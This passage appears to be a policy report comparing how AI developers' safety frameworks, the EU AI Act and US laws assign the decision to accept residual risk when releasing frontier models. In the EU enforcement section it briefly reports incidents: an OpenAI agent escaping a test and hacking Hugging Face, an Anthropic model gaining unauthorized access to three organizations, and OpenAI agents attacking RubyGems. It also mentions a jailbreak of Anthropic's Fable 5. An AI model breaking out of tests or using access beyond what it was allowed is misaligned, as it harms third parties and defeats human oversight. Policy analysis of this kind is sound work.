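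The harder objection is that version 3 replaces a rule with the judgment of two executives, who decide whether the argument for going ahead is convincing. Under version 2, an outsider could at least ask whether the required safeguards existed.

Anthropic can reply that the old rule also depended on judgment, and its experience with Claude Opus 4.6 supports this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

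The same episode also supports the critics, because Anthropic removed a requirement just as its models were getting close to triggering it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. The company did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5, so it was not hiding the problem.

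Anthropic has since refined the higher threshold twice. Under version 3.4, a model doesn't cross it if AI progress stays steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating. That distinction is reasonable, but it also means that AI could be doing a large share of the research without triggering the strictest rules.

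Anthropic did pause after giving up the rule. On 30 November 2026, three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.2, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the pause and sets no condition for ending it, so Anthropic's leaders can end it when they decide that they have done enough. Under version 2, a pause would have ended once the required safeguards were in place.

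## Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Anthropic's policy identifies the two officers who decide on a release, but most of the other large American developers are less specific. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) assigns it to executive officers "or their delegates". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, identifies two posts. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from February 2025, refers to "senior leadership". xAI's rules (2026), which took effect on 30 June, attribute the decision only to the company.

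| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse a release | Is accepting residual risk a named step? | Who can amend the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Not specified | "The appropriate governance function" | The same function, by withholding approval | Yes, the last of five steps | Not specified; "corporate governance bodies" review updates |
| Microsoft | Not specified | Executive officers or their delegates | The board has oversight, but no stated power over a release | No, but the decision weighs residual risk against benefits | Not specified; the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates |
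| Meta | Not specified; several teams review the risk assessment | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board oversees compliance, but has no stated power over a release | Assessing it is a step; accepting it is part of the deployment decision | The same two officers confirm updates |
| Amazon | Not specified; the evaluation team reports its results | "Senior leadership" | Not specified | No | Not specified; review at least once a year |
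| xAI | Not specified in the acceptance step | "xAI" | "xAI" may shut down a system after an incident | Yes | "xAI"; the introduction mentions no individual |

### Google's five steps

Google is the clearest of the five about when it accepts a risk. Version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, puts the work in this order:

1. **Risk identification.** Staff look for ways in which a model could cause severe harm. They currently track four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for automated AI research and misalignment.
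2. **Inherent-risk assessment.** Testers estimate what the model could do without safeguards and compare the results with set capability levels. A "critical" level could lead to severe harm, and a lower "tracked" level to significant harm.
3. **Mitigation.** Staff add safeguards such as trained refusals, monitoring and protection against theft.
4. **Residual-risk assessment.** They test the safeguards and judge how much risk remains. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case.
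5. **Acceptance.** The governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google may then deploy the model externally.

Assessing inherent risk first prevents safeguards from hiding a dangerous ability, a problem OpenAI identified in its own earlier method. It also affects who has to act, because if testers conclude that a model has reached none of the levels, Google DeepMind automatically treats its risk as acceptable and requires no further approval. A tester who places a model just below the lowest level has, in effect, accepted its risk for the company.

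Google partly protects against close calls by setting "alert thresholds" a little below the critical levels and analyzing more closely any model that crosses one. But if the analysts find that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

For misuse, Google requires the final step, risk acceptance, only before an external deployment, so staff can use a model that would help someone build a weapon without anyone having accepted that risk. For models that could accelerate AI research or evade oversight, Google also requires approval for high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security systems.

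Google's governance function may consider that rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards when it judges whether a misuse risk is acceptable. Google requires no additional approval for using this "marginal risk" argument, but Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on it.

Google's framework doesn't specify whether the governance function is one executive, a committee or several layers of review. The company writes that it has "clearly defined" responsibilities at every level and procedures for escalating problems, but the framework doesn't list them. Google's staff may know whose approval they need, but the public cannot tell whether the person who approves a release also runs the product that depends on it.

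xAI has an acceptance step too. The company promises to apply criteria, with a safety margin, to each risk and to the overall risk, although the field has no agreed way of adding different risks together. The previous version of the framework, by xAI (2025), had two numerical limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

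xAI's current acceptance step has neither figure. The company says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Dropping the honesty limit may have reduced protection only slightly, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. But outsiders could have checked a result against the old limits in a way that they can't check an overall judgment.

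### How far can Microsoft's officers delegate?

At Microsoft, staff rate a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive both ratings and a recommendation that makes three arguments:

- The safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium.
- The model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk.
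- The safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

The officers or delegates then make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff prepared the recommendation as a good-faith attempt to find the model's full capabilities and reduce its risks.

Microsoft sets no minimum rank for a delegate. It doesn't specify whether a delegate may pass the decision on, or whether the officers must make some decisions themselves. Read literally, the rule would let an officer delegate the decision to the manager whose team built the model. The good-faith check would mean little if the person who wrote the recommendation also approved it, which suggests a limit, but the framework doesn't prohibit one person from doing both.

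On an older training page, Microsoft described its Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the "most sensitive, novel, and significant" AI matters. If that is still the practice, these executives should decide whether to release a highly capable model, and delegation would cover more routine cases. The 2026 framework doesn't repeat the rule, so outsiders can't assume that it still applies.

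Delegation is reasonable in itself. Microsoft's rules cover heavily retrained models as well as new ones, and an executive who had to approve them all might sign without reading the evidence. A specialist with a week to study one model could make a better decision. Microsoft already rates risk before safeguards, so it could require its officers to approve any model rated high or critical and leave the rest to specialists, much as the US military sends serious hazards to senior officials.

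A delegate's authority has one published limit. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it can't bring a risk down to medium, so neither an officer nor a delegate may accept a high residual risk under its framework. OpenAI had a similar ceiling until 2025. But Microsoft is still working out its acceptance criteria for two of the five capabilities it tracks, so whoever decides on those has no published standard to apply. The two are harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

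### Meta's two officers

Meta's rules are more specific, but they contradict each other on who can approve deployment. In its description of the decision, Meta writes that the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk will approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In a later section on accountability, deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

If the director were ready to approve a model while the Chief AI Officer was travelling, the release could go ahead under the first passage but would have to wait under the second. Both passages would let the Chief AI Officer release a model over the director's objection, so the director has no veto. The director also works under the Chief AI Officer, who controls the money, staff and computing power for the director's work. Anthropic's policy seems to require both its officers to agree, so the second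 signature offers more protection there.

The two Meta officers also assign the model's risk level before safeguards, which determines what protections it needs. They therefore influence both the standard for release and the decision on whether the model meets it. Meta limits this discretion somewhat with numerical examples. On BioTIER, a set of prompts about biological weapons, a model would have to refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks. The 40% threshold is low, since a model could respond unsafely to most of the attacks and still pass. Meta may require more of a riskier model.

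Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of its framework anonymously. Reports will go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the director. An employee who believed that the Chief AI Officer and the director had approved a model improperly would therefore be sending the complaint to both of them as well as to the governance team.

### Risk owners and reporting lines

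The title "risk owner" can suggest more authority than the role has at xAI. In its section on incidents, xAI designates risk owners who are responsible for reducing identified risks and watching for emergencies. Neither duty includes deciding whether to release a model. ISO's risk owner also has authority over the risk, whereas an xAI risk owner might have to control a risk that someone else accepted.

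Amazon uses no such title. If a model exceeds one of the capability thresholds in Amazon's framework, the evaluation team reports this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and reviews their test results as part of a go or no-go decision. Amazon doesn't specify whether senior leadership means those three people, other executives or the chief executive.

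Amazon moved its foundation-model work under senior vice president Peter DeSantis in December 2025, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*, so he is presumably the first recipient of the finding. If he also makes the final decision, the executive responsible for building the model accepts its risk. He is less likely to do so quietly because the reporting rule also sends the finding to the security chief and the lawyers. But the framework gives them no veto and doesn't mention residual risk, so senior leadership can approve the safeguards without anyone recording the remaining risk.

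### Stopping a release and changing the rules

Microsoft and Meta say only that their boards provide oversight, and Amazon's governance rules don't mention a board. Directors can usually overrule management under ordinary company law, but none of the three frameworks requires anyone to tell the board before a release. To overrule a release decision, a board would have to learn of it and intervene on its own initiative.

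The advisers are also hard to identify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI end leadership's ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. That rule is easier to criticize partly because OpenAI published it. The index couldn't make the same recommendation to Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, because their frameworks don't identify a standing group whose advice leadership might override.

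Control over amendments matters most at Meta, whose framework changed substantially in April 2026. Meta changed the measure for models at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for models at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It also lowered the threshold for reaching either level. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe, and is now whether it could "substantially contribute" to one.

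More models should therefore need safeguards than before, but a high or critical rating no longer determines the outcome by itself. Meta's two officers must now judge whether the safeguards are good enough. They must also confirm any change to the framework, whereas at Anthropic the board must approve amendments.

Meta publishes a justification for each change, which makes it harder to weaken its rules unnoticed. Microsoft publishes material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, so a new rule could govern a release before anyone outside the company had read it. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews revisions beforehand, but Microsoft doesn't specify whether the officer can block one.

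### Scoring the published rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of such frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute individual judgments.

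Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company combining the group's best practices would score 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would score 75%. This gap is encouraging in one respect, because a company can copy a rival's decision rule without waiting for better science.

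Most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

They were also weak on independent checks. The median score on having an executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail, earning 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each earned 25% for mentioning something close to one. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

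These scores measure what a company has promised in public. They can show that a framework doesn't identify the decision-maker, which matters to anyone trying to hold the company to its word, but the company may still have one. Google, for example, would get no credit for a strict committee it had never described, and a company could keep a high score while ignoring its own framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that the scoring involved subjective judgment.

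A low score may also reflect legal caution. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so a company's lawyers have a reason to write "the appropriate governance function" instead of a job title. Europe's code of practice, however, asks developers to assign responsibility for risks.

The scores are also out of date. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all issued new versions since the study, and only Amazon's seems unchanged. Meta would probably score higher now on naming who is responsible, because its April revision added the two officers. xAI might score lower on measurable limits.

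### Open weights: a decision nobody can withdraw

Most of these rules rely on a company being able to correct a mistake. Google updates its assessments after a release and sends important changes back to the governance function, and xAI may shut a system down. Neither measure works once a company publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall other people's copies, monitor how those copies are used or install better safeguards on them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may also let people remove the safeguards a model was trained with.

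Whoever approves an open release therefore accepts the risk for as long as the copies exist, including risks from tools and attack methods that nobody has invented yet. Google normally expects a company to protect a dangerous model's weights from theft, but it may make an exception for an open release if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The governance function must still find the residual risk of misuse acceptable.

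Meta requires tougher tests before an open release. Its testers must consider attackers who retrain the model, and they train it further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. Meta argues that open models let outside researchers find faults the company has missed. This is a real benefit, but Meta could not fix those faults in copies that people already have.

A company can reduce the uncertainty by offering a model through its own products first and publishing the weights after it has seen how people misuse the model. But neither Google nor Meta requires more senior approval to publish weights than to launch a chatbot, which the company could switch off.

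## The European Union: the developer judges and the regulator can object

OpenAI, Anthropic and the other American developers can amend their frameworks, which are company policies. To offer a model in the European Union, they must also obey the AI Act. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers specific to highly capable models. The developer still decides whether to accept the risk that remains. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can object, but a developer doesn't need its approval to release a model.

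The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 gives the model's provider, usually its developer, four duties:

- test the model, including with simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

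The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how to decide. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the Act's duties in its Safety and Security chapter, which companies may sign voluntarily. Following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office may still object to a decision made in accordance with it.

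### How a signatory accepts a risk

The chapter makes acceptance a separate step, called Commitment 4 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. It has four parts:

1. **Criteria.** For each systemic risk, the developer defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer also explains how it will use them to judge each risk and the overall risk.
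2. **Safety margin.** The developer allows for tests that underestimated the model, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that people may get around.
3. **Determination.** The developer applies the criteria, with the margin, and concludes whether the risks are acceptable.
4. **Decision.** The developer goes ahead only if they are. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

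The fourth part is stricter than several companies' own rules. It makes no exception for a model whose benefits outweigh its risks, or for one that adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose, although a developer could try to build either argument into its criteria. The first two parts are looser, since the chapter sets no limit on acceptable risk and requires only an "appropriate" safety margin.

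A signatory must approve its framework, including the criteria, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. By then it may already have the test results. It can change a tier later if it records the reasons and sends the AI Office the updated framework within five business days.

### Who is responsible for what

Signatories must also divide responsibility for systemic risk among parts of the company. The chapter describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient, though a company may choose another.

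| Responsibility | Who holds it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run areas such as research or products | Manage the risks and the response to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither, such as a chief risk officer | Conduct risk assessments and monitor the process |
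| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Tell the board or independent body whether the process is adequate |

This goes further than most published American frameworks. The third role is close to the independent risk executive that Campos and colleagues proposed. Management must also oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to all four roles. OpenAI's agreement with California includes no such promise of staff or money for its Safety and Security Committee.

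But none of the four roles includes the authority to accept the risk. The risk owners seem the obvious candidates, but they are also the executives with the most to gain from a release. The chief risk officer has no veto. A company could fill every role and still let its chief executive make the final decision alone.

### OpenAI's framework and its Irish board

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of how the company follows the European code, and it covers more than the Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

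If a model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". The company also promises to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that conclusion wrong. But it gives no figure for an acceptable level, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. That framework assigns the decision to the chief executive.

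Its example of a safety margin is to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold when tests can't rule that out. This can put the model in a higher tier, which calls for stronger safeguards, but it doesn't determine how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place.

OpenAI's tiers also have two gaps compared with the code. The code requires a tier that the model has not reached. The highest of OpenAI's three tiers for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September, so OpenAI no longer meets this requirement unless it has since added a fourth tier. For harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, OpenAI has published no tiers and calls its approach exploratory. The full version it gives the AI Office may be more complete.

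OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU. Its board of directors exercises "systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes". OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to this board and to the Safety and Security Committee, but doesn't state that either must approve them.

Suppose the chief executive in San Francisco approves a worldwide launch, and the Irish directors think the remaining risk is too high. The framework doesn't give them a vote, a veto or a right to see the test results beforehand. Because their company is the provider, they could refuse to offer the model in the EU, and their best argument would be that offering it would break the law. The parent company could probably replace them, as the owner of a subsidiary normally can, but if they resigned over the launch, they would attract the AI Office's attention.

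Even if the Irish board's refusal succeeded, it would apply only to Europe. OpenAI could still launch the model elsewhere, which would leave Europeans exposed to the risk. For example, a criminal in another country could use it to attack a hospital in Dublin.

The arrangement also does not fit the code well. In the code's suggested structure, the overseers supervise the executives who run research and products. At OpenAI those executives work for the parent company, and the Irish board has no authority over them. The Safety and Security Committee would be the more natural overseer because it can halt a release everywhere.

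### What the AI Office receives, and when

Providers send the AI Office a good deal of information, and signatories of the code must meet these deadlines:

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk | Two weeks after the developer knows that it does or will |
| Safety framework, without redactions | Five business days after the company approves it |
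| Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Updated Model Report | Five business days after approval; at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |

The Model Report must justify the decision to accept the risk, list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company made the decision. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office may learn who approved a model even when the public doesn't.

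A company notifies the AI Office but does not need its approval to launch a model. It can submit its Model Report on launch day, and no rule requires it to wait for a reply. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. For a model launched on 3 September 2026, as Astra was, the full report could arrive as late as 24 September.

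The developer must evaluate an advanced model before it reaches the EU market. The Commission can also evaluate models before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, but a developer doesn't have to wait for it to do so. Some official and press statements make the system sound stricter. For example, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in July 2026 that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

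### Powers to investigate, restrict and fine

The AI Office's authority comes mainly from four articles of the Act, all of which the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes these articles for German software teams.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
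| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. A developer could therefore be fined for hiding how it decided to release a model, even if the model was safe.

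Article 93 gives the Commission something like a power to reverse the developer's decision, but only for the European market. Using it takes time, because the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding. Separate rules on evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They let a company comment in writing on preliminary findings and consult the file. These protections are reasonable, but developers release new models so often that a model might be out of date before the Commission finished with it.

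### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which were not already in informal contact with the Office.

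The Office made more serious requests after two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three other organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported from Euronews' coverage. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

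Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could go further and "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". As of early December, it had not announced a fine or an order against a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September, a week after Astra's release. At least in Anthropic's case, the testing seems to have grown out of a voluntary offer. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that the company had offered the agency access to Mythos before the Commission could demand it.

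The summer's incidents also expose a possible gap in the law. Constantin reported that lawyers had told journalists the Act exempts research, which would mean it doesn't cover the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, a developer may accept the risk of a dangerous test without answering to the AI Office, even when the test harms another company. The code asks signatories to assess risks throughout development, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act's scope.

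Incident reports have a similar weakness, because the company has to start the process. In another security incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI may have judged that the attack didn't qualify. The AI Office knew about the attack anyway and was in contact with the company.

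### Companies that did not sign

The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the company's step for accepting risk follows that chapter closely. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

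Although Meta refused to sign the code, it is still subject to Article 55 and to fines, and it has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission has suggested that companies that don't sign compare their own measures with the code, and warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta has more freedom than signatories over its methods, including how it divides responsibility for risk, but a less clear idea of what the AI Office will look for.

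### Should the developer be the judge?

The usual argument for letting the developer accept the risk is that its staff know the model best, because they trained it, can test versions without safeguards, and see how people use it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chapter's drafters had called for 100 people in the Office's safety unit, and expected the duties to apply to between five and 15 providers. If the unit had to approve every model, and ten providers each released six a year, it would have to approve more than one a week. Updates that fix faults might have to wait in the same queue.

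The objection is that the developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk. It could define a risk tier so high that none of its models reach it, choose a narrow safety margin, and truthfully report that every risk was acceptable under its own criteria. Signatories must normally use independent evaluators as well, but the online reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply with the code, and one for companies that can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Evaluators can also show that a developer has underestimated a model without having any say over how much risk the developer may accept.

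Knowledge and speed are good reasons to let the developer judge whether a model meets a criterion, but not to let it choose the criterion. Deciding what probability of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable doesn't require access to the model, and the decision wouldn't need to be repeated for every release. American aviation divides the work this way, with a regulator that sets the limit. But nobody can yet measure a frontier model's risk well enough to check it against a numerical limit. Common capability tiers would be more practical, since developers already test for capabilities and the AI Office could compare their results. The chapter's drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, which would give the Commission a chance to introduce these tiers.

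## The United States: disclosure, audits and proposals for government approval

No American law written for AI lets an agency order a developer to withdraw a model, a power the European Commission has. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the White House has persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors. The company still decides whether to release a model. Several proposals in Congress would give the federal government a role in that decision, and in June 2026 the government took such a role without a new law.

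### California's vetoed limit on risk

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have limited the risk a developer could accept. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

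The developer would have first judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, without needing permission to deploy. If the state's attorney general disagreed, the attorney general could have sued, and a judge would have decided. Unlike a signatory of the European code, the developer would therefore have faced a limit it had not written itself. But no court had ruled on how much risk from an AI model is unreasonable, so companies would have had to guess where the limit lay. The final bill also reserved its largest fines for violations that had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

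SB 1047, as introduced, would also have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury, so a false certificate could have been a crime. The certificate would have gone to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. In August 2024, after objections from developers including Anthropic, legislators removed the agency and the penalty of perjury. The amended bill would have had the officer sign a statement to the attorney general instead, with civil penalties for a false one.

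The amended statement still required the signing officer to assess the harm the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent it. The officer also had to describe the materials they had reviewed, so one who hadn't read the evidence would have had to admit it or lie. But the first statement could be submitted up to 30 days after the model's release, so the signature would not have authorized the release.

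Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to which models it covered. He wrote that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether customers would use a model in a risky setting. The law he signed a year later dropped the bill's limit on risk.

### Three state laws that leave the decision with the company

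| Measure | Limit on the risk of a release | Does a named person have to sign? | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, the chief technology officer or someone more senior | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | No, but the company designates senior staff responsible for compliance | A court, if the attorney general sues |
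| The RAISE Act taking effect on 1 January 2027 | None | Not to approve a release | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | None known | None known | No known power |

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It doesn't have to name the person who decides, so Google's reference to an "appropriate governance function" seems to satisfy the law. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

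The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI's announcement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" is arguably a statement about catastrophic risk. California could fine OpenAI if the company knew it was false or misleading, but not if it was an honest and reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with $10 billion in turnover up to $300 million.

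New York's legislature at first went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law drops the prohibition and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must register with the state, but the state doesn't approve their models through registration.

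If New York sued a developer under the 2025 text, the judge would have to decide whether the model was too dangerous to release. Under the text that takes effect in January, the judge would mainly ask whether the developer had followed its own framework and told the truth about it, so a developer with a lenient framework could pass easily.

SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. An auditor could find, for example, that a chief executive approved a model before staff finished the assessment the company's framework requires. But unless someone else sets a limit on risk, the auditor can only check the company against its own rules. An annual audit will also usually come after the model's release.

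*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A coalition of advocacy groups argued the opposite in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wants the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". It doesn't ask for the government to approve each model, so companies could still make their own release decisions, but they would have to meet the government's standards.

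### How Washington forced a withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". Compliance is voluntary, and the order doesn't let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). About two weeks later, the administration used a different law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

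According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify removing the models for everyone. The administration then imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

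White House officials first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. By then, Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak that started the dispute, but it had not met the original demand.

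The government had therefore accepted some residual risk, although it never published the standard it applied. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put his name to the conditions, warning Anthropic in a letter that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company breaks its commitments.

OpenAI had planned a wider release of its GPT-5.6 models, but later that month, at the government's request, it limited them to a small group of organizations that the White House had vetted. Officials had already shown what they could do to Anthropic, so the request may have had much the same effect as a veto.

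In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Large developers had seen the framework in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favors established companies, which can prepare for a review whose rules their smaller rivals have not read.

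### The White House Accord

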